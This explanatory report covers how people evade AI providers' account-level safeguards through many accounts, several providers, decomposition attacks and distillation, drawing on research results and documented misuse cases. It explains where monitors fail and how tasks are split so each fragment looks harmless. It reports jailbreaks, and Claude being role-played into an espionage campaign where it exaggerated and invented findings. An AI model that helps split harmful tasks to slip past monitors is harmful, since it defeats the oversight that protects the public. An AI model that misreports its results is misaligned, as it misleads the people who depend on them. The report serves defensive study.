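# Evading account-level AI safeguards with many accounts, providers and open-weight models

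## What do account-level safeguards see, and what do they miss?

AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access through customer accounts. Some customers want help with fraud, break-ins or weapons, and providers look for them partly by monitoring what each account does over time. An *account-level safeguard* is a check of an account's request history that can lead to a restriction or ban.

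Account-level safeguards depend on each account representing one person and capturing most of that person's AI use. This is usually true enough, but not when someone splits a task across many accounts or several providers, or does part of it with a model on their own computer.

### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes safeguards staff and training teams working together so that the company's model, Claude, refuses to help with illegal activities and recognises attempts to produce malicious code. This training doesn't stop every harmful request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared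 with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's traffic in real time, each for a specific kind of harm. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and can run several at once. When one flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. The traffic amounts to trillions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), so classifiers have to use little compute, and they have to avoid disrupting harmless users.

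Developers also examine an account's record. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that breaks its rules "only in aggregate", such as an automated influence operation. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk, and it considers more context when monitoring those users. Human reviewers also read flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*.

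Providers can also sanction users. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists the activity that typically leads to a warning, including attempts to get around its safety systems. Anthropic also warns users and, in severe cases, terminates their accounts. When OpenAI bans an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. This works only if OpenAI can tell which accounts belong to the same user.

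Judging an account by its history also requires the provider to keep records, which some customers don't want. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under zero data retention, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. The provider therefore can't compare them with later requests. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has introduced a 30-day retention rule for some of its models. Anthropic explains on a help page that it did so because some attacks become visible only across multiple requests.

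Business customers objected, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer's own staff, while the logs stay in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to start rolling this out in autumn 2026. It seems to restore the ability to look back over only one customer's traffic, so if a task were split between two customers' accounts, each customer would have only part of the record.

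### Splitting a task

A *decomposition attack* splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, called *fragments*, and then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses a strong, guarded model run by a provider and a weak model without guardrails on the attacker's own machine. The weak model is typically an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without its developer's servers. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers the fragments, and the weak model combines the answers. Ideally for the attacker, the strong model would refuse none of the fragments, so nobody has to trick it.

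A *stateless* monitor judges each request alone. In principle, it can catch an outright request for something harmful, but it has much less evidence when the request is split into fragments. Brown and colleagues measured this difference with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open-weight safety classifier. They mixed prompts derived from questions that guarded models refuse with prompts derived from a hazardous-knowledge test whose questions the same models almost always answer, and had the classifier sort the two. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on fragments. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Large providers presumably run better classifiers, so the absolute scores matter less than the gap between jailbreaks and fragments, which remained after the extra training.

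A *stateful* monitor also uses earlier requests, so its designer has to decide whose requests to include. Brown and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps a buffer of each user's most suspicious requests and runs a classifier on the whole buffer whenever a new request arrives. This requires a stable identifier, such as an account. They concede that a determined adversary could rotate accounts, but argue that each new account takes effort and perhaps another payment or verification method, and that the switching may itself look odd to the provider.

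### Accounts, people and groups

*Sybil accounts* look independent, but one party controls them all. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the term for a problem in peer-to-peer networks. These networks store copies of data on several computers so that no single bad one can destroy the data. If one computer can pose as many, all the copies may end up on it. Douceur distinguished the *entity* (the real party) from the *identity* (what that party presents to others). He argued that, without a central authority to vouch that entities and identities match one to one, an entity can present several identities except under conditions that no large network meets.

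Two of his lemmas apply to accounts. First, if the only test of a newcomer is whether it has enough of some resource, an attacker with ρ times as much of it as the poorest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. Second, if the tests do not all take place at the same moment, the attacker can create any number of identities by using a resource for one, getting it back, and using it again for the next. People sign up for AI services one at a time, so a test that requires only a reusable resource does not cap the number of accounts.

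An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it can act as the central authority. But it can vouch only for what it can verify, and it will often rely on someone else's verification, such as a bank's. Douceur warned that when systems rely on an outside mechanism in this way, a change made to that mechanism for unrelated reasons can undo their security.

Identity is only part of the problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to group the same requests. A *linkable group* is the set of requests that a provider can tell belong together, for example through a shared account, a shared payment method or timing. An *access coalition* is the person or group that receives a set of answers and can combine them, whether or not the provider can see the connection.

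Coalitions and linkable groups don't always match. One person with three unconnected accounts is a single coalition spread over three linkable groups. A company that builds a product on Claude and serves thousands of people through one account may be a single linkable group containing thousands of coalitions. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic invites, but does not require, such companies to send a hashed (scrambled) ID for each end user, which helps it pinpoint violations.

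### One task, four routes

Someone might want help with a task that every provider would refuse outright. The task needs three answers, A, B and C, which they would combine on their own computer. Harmless users also ask for each answer, and any two are useless without the third.

| Route | Who sees which piece | Who could connect the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One account at one provider | The provider sees A, B and C in a single history | The provider, with a stateful monitor on the account |
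| Three accounts at one provider | The provider sees A, B and C, each in a separate history | The provider, if it can link the accounts or compares requests across them |
| Three providers | Each provider sees one piece | No provider alone; all of them together, if they share records and can match the customer |
| Two providers and a local model | One provider sees A, another sees B, and C never leaves the attacker's computer | Nobody can connect all three; the two providers together could connect A and B |

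An account-level safeguard has its best chance of stopping an attacker who uses only one account. The attacker needs every piece of the task, so blocking any one of them stops it. But the monitor has to detect the pattern before the provider releases the last answer. A later ban can cut short a longer campaign, but it can't take back answers the attacker has already saved.

If someone splits a task into requests A, B and C and sends each from a different account, the provider still holds all three requests, but each account's history contains only one. A monitor that reads one history at a time then does no better than one with no memory. The provider can link the accounts through something they share, such as a payment card, or it can compare requests by content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that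 clusters related requests from all users and passes suspicious clusters to a language model for review. But clustering by content can also group three strangers who happen to ask for A, B and C. Sun and colleagues observe that a monitor can split one coalition into pieces if it keeps a separate memory for each account, and can merge unrelated people if it keeps one memory for everybody.

When the three requests are split across three providers, diligence inside one company no longer helps. A provider could know exactly who its customer is and keep every log forever, and still hold only A. If it bans the customer, they can still get B and C from other providers. Someone would have to compare all three providers' records and establish that the three customers, possibly using three names, are the same. A *reseller*, a business that passes its customers' requests to models through its own accounts,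 could happen to be in a position to do this. If all three requests went through the same reseller, it would hold the full set, while each provider would see only the reseller.

If the attacker produces C with a local model, providers that share all their records still see only A and B. These do not complete the task, and a harmless customer may well have asked for them too. This route works only if the local model is good enough to produce C. If it could also produce A and B, the attacker would not need a provider, and account-level safeguards would have nothing to monitor. As open-weight models improve, less of a task has to go through any provider.

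### What a defender may not know

Depending on the route, the defender can't see what a request provides, who sent it, or where the answer goes.

Good classifiers do well at recognising what a request asks for. Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that models refuse, then tested how well eight scoring methods could pick out requests for a needed piece from ordinary traffic. Five of the eight scored between 0.97 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-Guard's 0.60 came from a much harder test, because it had to work out whether a harmful question lay behind a request, while Sun's methods only had to recognise that the request was for a needed piece.

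Sun and colleagues encountered the same problem when they compared the attacker's fragments with *matched controls*. A matched control is a harmless user's request for the same thing that the attacker requests in a fragment. The same five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on this comparison, after the researchers deleted boilerplate that only the controls contained. A provider that blocked A wherever it appeared would stop the attack but also turn away every matched control. Researchers therefore judge a defence by two numbers together. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful tasks for which the attacker obtains every necessary piece. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests, conversations or users that the monitor flags. Studies differ in which of these they count, so their false positive rates are not always comparable.

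Identifying who sent a request raises Douceur's question of whether different identities belong to the same entity. The one-account and three-account routes differ on this point. If the provider could establish that three accounts have one owner, it could read their histories as one. Payment records, identity checks and know-your-customer rules (duties to establish who a customer is, assess the risk and keep records, as banks must) can help establish this.

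Even a perfect identity check would not show where answers go after a provider returns them. Two colleagues with genuine accounts in their own names can each ask for part of a task and share the answers, which makes them one access coalition. Sun and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds in which a provider's logs are identical, with requests for A, B and C arriving from three linkable groups. The groups pool their answers in one world and are strangers in the other. The researchers prove that no monitor using only those logs can distinguish between the two worlds.

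The paper also defines an ideal monitor, as a yardstick, that can see the coalitions. It blocks only the request that would complete a task, so it stops every attack and turns away no harmless user. No provider has anything like it. Providers can investigate who sent a request, but they then have to assume that only the sender will use the answer.

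## What does an attacker gain by combining several models?

Splitting a task between models takes effort and loses some context, so it's worthwhile only if the guarded model supplies something that the attacker's own model can't.

Combining models lets an attacker split a task that may be beyond any one of them. The most capable models tend to refuse harmful requests, and the models that refuse nothing tend to be less capable, but the difficult and harmful parts of a task are often separate. For example, an attacker can have a capable model write a working program, which is hard but ordinary, so the model has no reason to refuse. A weaker model that doesn't refuse harmful requests can then add a security flaw to the finished program, which may be fairly easy.

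### Two models against one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this idea experimentally in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

Jones and colleagues describe an attacker who has a set of models. At each step the attacker picks one, sends it a prompt and reads the reply. The attacker wins if some output passes a test for the harmful result within a fixed number of tries. If every model in the set is a copy of the same one, this is ordinary misuse of a single model, so any extra gain has to come from differences between the models. Under this definition, someone who could write the harmful output unaided could also win by getting any model to copy it out. Jones and colleagues therefore consider only attackers who need to automate the work or who want something beyond human ability, and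 their experiments are mostly about automation.

They tried two kinds of decomposition. In *manual decomposition*, a person decides where to split the task, the guarded model produces the complicated harmless part, and the weak model alters it. They used this to produce explicit images and code with a deliberate vulnerability. In *automated decomposition*, the weak model proposes harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the guarded model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples. They used this to produce hacking scripts and tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician.

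The table gives success rates for some of the pairs. Jones and colleagues tested most models alone in two ways, with a single prompt and with the same split but one model doing every part, and the table shows the better result. (They tested the image generator DALL-E 3 alone only with a single prompt.)

| Task | Weak model alone | Guarded model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
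| Vulnerable code: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Vulnerable code: Llama 2 13B and Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet failed on the hacking scripts because they refused at least 96% of the time, while the Mistral models responded 99% of the time but usually got the script wrong. The Llama 2 13B row shows that the weak model has to be good enough to use the strong model's help.

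For the tweets, the paper's main text gives only the gains over the single models, which were 5% when the target was one user and 33% when the same tweets had to work on two. GPT-4 simulated the users from the tweet histories of accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. No real person read the tweets, so this result is very weak evidence of whether they would persuade anybody.

GPT-4 also graded the code and the scripts, and a language model had written the tasks. Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to check the code without a model's help. They labelled the images by hand, in shuffled order, without knowing which method had produced each one. A jump from 3% to 43% is probably too large for grading errors to explain, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact rates. Jones and colleagues also made no serious attempt to jailbreak the guarded models, so the results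 don't show that combining models works better than the alternatives.

### Measuring what leaks across several answers

Jones and colleagues counted finished harmful outputs. Some attackers instead want knowledge, which they can piece together from several answers that each seem harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) call such an attacker an *inferential adversary* in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. An inferential adversary can learn a little or a lot, whereas a jailbreak either forces out a forbidden answer or doesn't.

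To measure how much, they look at the confidence of the attacker's own model. Let q be a forbidden question, a\* its correct answer, and h everything that the attacker has collected from the guarded model. The attacker's model gives a\* the probability p(a\*|q) before the attack and p(a\*|h,q) after it. The *impermissible information leakage* is then:

IIL = p(a\*|h,q) × log [ p(a\*|h,q) / p(a\*|q) ]

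The logarithm makes the leakage larger when the probability rises by a larger ratio, and the factor in front makes it smaller when the attacker remains almost as ignorant as before. For example, rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second 0.02. In one of the paper's biology examples, the attacker's model initially gave the correct answer a probability of 10% and a wrong answer 84%. After three fragments, it gave the correct answer 98.5%, a leakage of about 2.25.

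The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues kept the 744 questions that safety filters flagged. Three small open-weight models served as attackers against four larger models, one of which the researchers had retrained to remove hazardous knowledge. The attacker could send at most six requests per question. On average, decomposition leaked more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak, and triggered the filters less often.

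Decomposition also sometimes failed because fragments lacked the context that the larger model needed to answer them, or merely repeated the forbidden question. It works better when someone can reason from the parts of a question to its answer than when the question is purely factual and may not break down usefully.

The paper's theoretical part explains why it is hard to defend against this without also restricting harmless users. Even if a provider could guarantee that no single interaction leaks more than some small amount ε, the total leakage over k interactions could still reach kε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. This holds whether the requests come from one account or from k. A limit on leakage also limits what harmless users can learn if what they want to know overlaps with what the attacker wants to know.

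### Misuse uplift

Neither study establishes how much a guarded model adds on questions it would refuse. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. They also report that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse Jones and colleagues' example tasks. An attacker could therefore give a guarded model questions and tasks like these directly, without combining models.

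They define *misuse uplift* on a set of harmful tasks T as:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak unguarded model completes when the attacker asks it directly. Subtracting r_weak matters because an attack that completes 80% of the tasks gives no uplift if the weak model alone would also complete 80%.

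A fair test therefore needs questions that weak models get wrong and guarded models refuse, but that a capable model could answer if it were willing. Brown and colleagues built a pipeline to produce them, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which they first posted in June 2025 and later revised. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more harmful and more difficult, which gave 4,800 candidates. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer, and then the 1,227 of these that Claude refused. Finally, they dropped every question that their weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, didn't get wrong in at least four runs out of five. Fifty biology questions were left. (An appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 candidates, so the starting number is uncertain.)

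The last filter removed most of the questions Claude had refused, which means weak open-weight models could already answer many of them fairly often. Refusing to answer those questions protects nobody from an attacker who has such a model.

Qwen2.5-7B split each of the remaining fifty questions and combined the answers, with up to twelve calls to the guarded model per question. The table shows how often the attacker got the correct answer. The jailbreak column gives the best of four methods, and the decomposition column is for an improved version of the attack.

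| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 stands out because jailbreaks hardly worked on it but decomposition did. The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the misuse uplift, though, because refusals count as wrong answers. A model that refuses everything scores zero, while random guessing among four options scores 25%. The weak model scored close to 25%, so GPT-5's uplift was about 25 percentage points. Brown and colleagues also ran a control in which Qwen2.5-7B did every step itself, including answering the fragments, and it scored between 28% and 33%. Compared with that, GPT-5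 added 17 to 23 points, which is still a substantial gain but about half of what the headline figures suggest.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the fragments and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, so the attack relied on answers to fewer than half of them. Attackers have less reason to use decomposition when a model refuses less to begin with. On two such models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, an ordinary jailbreak worked better.

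The gain was also smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly. On ordinary WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 would answer anyway, splitting the question made the final answer less accurate. This helps to rule out the possibility that the attack did well on the biology questions simply because it uses more computation per question. Decomposition seems to produce worse answers than asking directly, but it helps when the model would refuse the direct question.

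Brown and colleagues then gave the attacker stronger open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with help, though its score may be inflated because a Qwen3 model had helped to set the answer key. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it had refused many of the questions itself. These results are consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that attacks generally succeed more often with a better weak model, because the attacker's total success can rise while the guarded model contributes a smaller share of it. That shrinking share matters more as open-weight models catch up. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker with an equally good model might still want the provider's faster hardware or better tools.

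### From fifty questions to real harm

The attacker in this test only has to recognise the right option out of four, so 50.6% is not the chance that GPT-5 helps someone make a weapon. In several of the published examples, the fragments go through the options one at a time. A real attacker has no such list and would have to come up with the candidates, turn the right one into a procedure and carry it out in a laboratory.

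The answer key is another weak point. An answer counts as correct because three language models agreed on it, and models can make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 both wrote the questions and helped decide the answers. But ten models' scores on this benchmark correlated closely with their scores on other difficult biology tests (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.11 for the biology part of WMDP), which would be surprising if the key were mostly noise.

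Fifty questions is also very few. The paper gives margins of about two points, but if the questions are a sample of the harmful questions somebody might ask, the standard error of a score near 50% is about seven points. GPT-5's gap between 18.7% and 50.6% is much too large for sampling error to explain, but sampling error could explain the differences between jailbreaks and decomposition on the two Claude models.

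The scores may also understate what an attacker could gain, because the attacker in the tests was a small model following a fixed routine. A knowledgeable person could probably ask better questions and notice bad answers. The scores also don't account for monitoring, which Brown and colleagues went on to test in 2026 against attacks from many accounts.

### Newer models and open-ended tasks

The 2026 studies use different tasks and measures, so their numbers don't line up with the fifty-question benchmark. They do go beyond multiple choice.

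Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, started from 600 harmful aims in several fields. The same unguarded 14-billion-parameter Qwen model split each aim into five neutral questions and later combined the answers. They varied only the model that answered the questions, comparing eight models from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2. Four language models then judged which of two results would give an attacker more practical help, and a comparison counted only if at least three agreed.

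Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to be more helpful to the attacker. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of its fragments outright and 19.2% in part, but it remained competitive in the comparisons because a partial refusal can still contain something useful. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11.1% outright, which left less to combine, and it was rated less harmful. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of its fragments without any refusal, compared with 48.3% for GPT-5 in the earlier benchmark, but the fragments were different, so this doesn't show that the newer model is less strict. A ranking of models also doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

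Liao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect the effect of size. Let R_n be the probability that model n's answers combine into something forbidden, and let R\* be the same probability for an ideal model that had learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. If k fragments are all of a similar kind, then:

|R_n − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ_n / 2)

Δ_n, the *excess loss*, measures how far the model's answers are from the ideal model's. It tends to fall as models grow. If the parts of a forbidden answer are already scattered through the training data, a better model's risk is therefore tied more closely to the risk latent in the data. The theorem doesn't imply that the risk must rise, and it gives no information once the right-hand side reaches 1. With five fragments, this happens when Δ_n, measured over a complete answer, is only 0.4. Long answers would probably exceed that, so the experiment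 is better evidence than the theorem.

*Magnet* (2026) is more cautious about how general the effect is. It tested nine models in two scenarios, sending the same requests in a single message, over one conversation or in separate sessions. Requests sent in separate sessions succeeded 37.4% of the time on average, but for some models splitting made no meaningful difference. As the requests became more spread out, refusals accounted for fewer of the failures. The other kind of failure the researchers looked for was lost context, the same drawback that appeared when Brown and colleagues split questions that a model would have answered anyway.

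An attacker can also combine two models before the harmful task begins. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open-weight models on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, which is a form of *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). They then tested the trained models on eight chemical weapons tasks and calculated how much of the gap between the weak and the strong model the training had closed:

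performance gap recovered = (trained − weak) / (strong − weak)

The result was about 39% for Llama 3.3 70B with a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model. After the training, the attacker can use the open-weight model alone, and the provider sees none of the harmful requests.

Kaunismaa and colleagues checked how well automatic grading works on written procedures, which these tasks called for. When they planted realistic mistakes in good answers, a method that counts technical keywords lowered the score in only 10.5% of cases. Their own method, in which a language model compares each part of the procedure with a reference answer, did so in 50.9%. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs of answers they compared, against 75% for counting keywords and 72% for always preferring the longer answer. Even the better method missed about half of the planted mistakes, which is a reason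 for some caution about Jones's and Liao's results as well, since both rely on language models as judges.

The gain grew with the guarded model's ability and with the amount of training data. But training on harmless answers was less effective than training on harmful ones, so the refusals did limit the attacker's gain.

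## What has been documented outside the laboratory?

Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they found on their own services. A company investigating real misuse sees only its own traffic so, unlike researchers testing an attack, it has to infer which accounts belong to the attacker and where the answers go.

The reports contain good evidence that people use many accounts, use several providers' models, and split harmful work into innocent-looking parts. They contain much less evidence of anyone combining these methods for a single task. The table sorts the main cases, which come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

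| Case | Many accounts | Several providers | One task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies copying Claude | Yes, thousands | Yes, in some campaigns | No |
| Espionage against about thirty organisations | Number not given | Not stated | Yes |
| Iranian malware and phishing tools | Yes, in 16 organisations | Not stated | Yes, but perhaps not between accounts |
| Guided rockets in Yemen | Number not given | Not stated | Yes, between sessions |
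| Fake news in Bangladesh | Yes, 29 | Probably, for images | No |
| Network of dating apps | Yes | Yes | No, each model had its own job |
| Platform for virologists | Yes | Yes | No, refused requests went to another model |

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the companies used the answers to train their own models, a form of distillation that its terms forbid. It also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

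MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. All three campaigns targeted skills such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries and grade answers, which can provide a reward signal for training another model. Anthropic doesn't break down the 24,000 accounts by company, except to say that Moonshot used hundreds.

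The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. It isn't clear how many of these accounts are among the 24,000.

This was bulk distillation, which differs from a decomposition attack in ways that matter for detection. The companies had no single harmful task to complete and needed no particular answer, so blocking some requests would only have left them with less training data. Bulk copying also leaves a pattern, and Anthropic describes variations of one ordinary prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. The 24,000 accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, compared with at most twelve calls per question in Brown and colleagues' benchmark. The February case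 is therefore strong evidence that an organisation can run thousands of accounts at one provider, at least for a while, but it is not evidence that anyone has used such accounts to hide the parts of a harmful task.

Anthropic had to establish that the accounts worked together and who was behind them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical patterns and at coordinated times. Anthropic says that request metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It identified MiniMax partly by comparing the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax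 redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It describes the kinds of evidence it used, and the mix of signals sounds plausible, but it didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the details. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, though neither fact makes the accusation false.

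CNN asked all three companies for comment, but its article includes no reply from any of them (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek also hadn't publicly answered a similar accusation that OpenAI made earlier that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers thought American claims that Moonshot had used distillation for Kimi K3, its newer model, lacked evidence. Their criticism was about that model, so it neither confirms nor refutes what Anthropic said in February.

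Anthropic's September 2026 report extends the accusation to seven Chinese companies. These are the numbers of exchanges it attributes to each, next to the February figures:

| Company | February disclosure | September report |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
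| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The February figures have no dates, so the two columns don't give a growth rate. DeepSeek's figure is about eighty times higher in the second column, but it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from more copying and how much from better detection. Some of the later traffic also came from ordinary customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts.

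Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Bans had limited effect on these campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even if Anthropic had correctly linked every account in a pool, it could have mistaken several companies for one.

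SenseTime got some of its training data without sending requests, by buying transcripts from vendors who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Claude's answers therefore reached a buyer the provider couldn't see, although this buyer wanted training data rather than the missing pieces of a harmful task.

### Smaller operations with many accounts

Running many accounts doesn't require a company's resources. Anthropic describes one person in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. The operator's software requested fabricated political news in fixed batches and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Each batch was itself fake news, so using many accounts spread out the volume of the work but did not disguise its purpose. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detections for the operator's habits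 because it expected the person to return.

OpenAI has found similar cases. In an October 2025 case study, OpenAI (2025) describes banning accounts used to develop malware, including tools for stealing credentials, and concludes that one Russian-speaking operator managed several of the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a network of accounts behind a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably based in China, that were used to write social media posts about data centres and tariffs. It doesn't give the number of accounts in either cluster. OpenAI thinks a social media team at a private company probably ran the data-centre campaign, so each account may have belonged to a different member of staff, which would look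 much like one person using several accounts.

Someone with several accounts also isn't necessarily dividing a harmful task between them. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a Russia-based team that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A provider that treated multiple accounts as proof of a split task would have been wrong here, even though the team was doing something Anthropic prohibits.

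### Work split into innocent-looking parts

The best-known example of splitting a task is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

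GTG-1002's software had Claude break an attack into small technical jobs and pass them to other instances of Claude. Anthropic writes that each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked progress and combined the results from many sessions. Unlike most laboratory attackers, the group apparently got the guarded model to do much of the work of splitting up the attack.

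It's hard to tell how much the splitting helped, because the operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Given that story, Claude might have done some of the jobs even if it had been shown more of the plan. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work.

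Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over about ten days, but it doesn't say how many there were or how the group divided the work among them. The group may have run all the parts of an intrusion through one account, used a separate account for each target, or deliberately scattered the parts across accounts. Only deliberate scattering would be hard for an account-level monitor to catch. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which suggests that looking at behaviour over time helped, although the campaign was already under way by then.

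An Iranian case in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes closer to combining many accounts with a split task. Someone used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator, to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke projects into web-development requests that each looked benign and spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for these requests, so the size of the effect isn't known. It also doesn't say that parts of the same project went to different accounts, and the extra accounts may just have provided more free usage.

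The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. A provider that keeps records can read all the sessions on one account together. But Anthropic again doesn't say how many accounts the group used, so it's unclear whether better monitoring of each account would have been enough.

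The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Engineering projects like this need help repeatedly, which gives the provider more chances to notice them. But the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

### Using several providers

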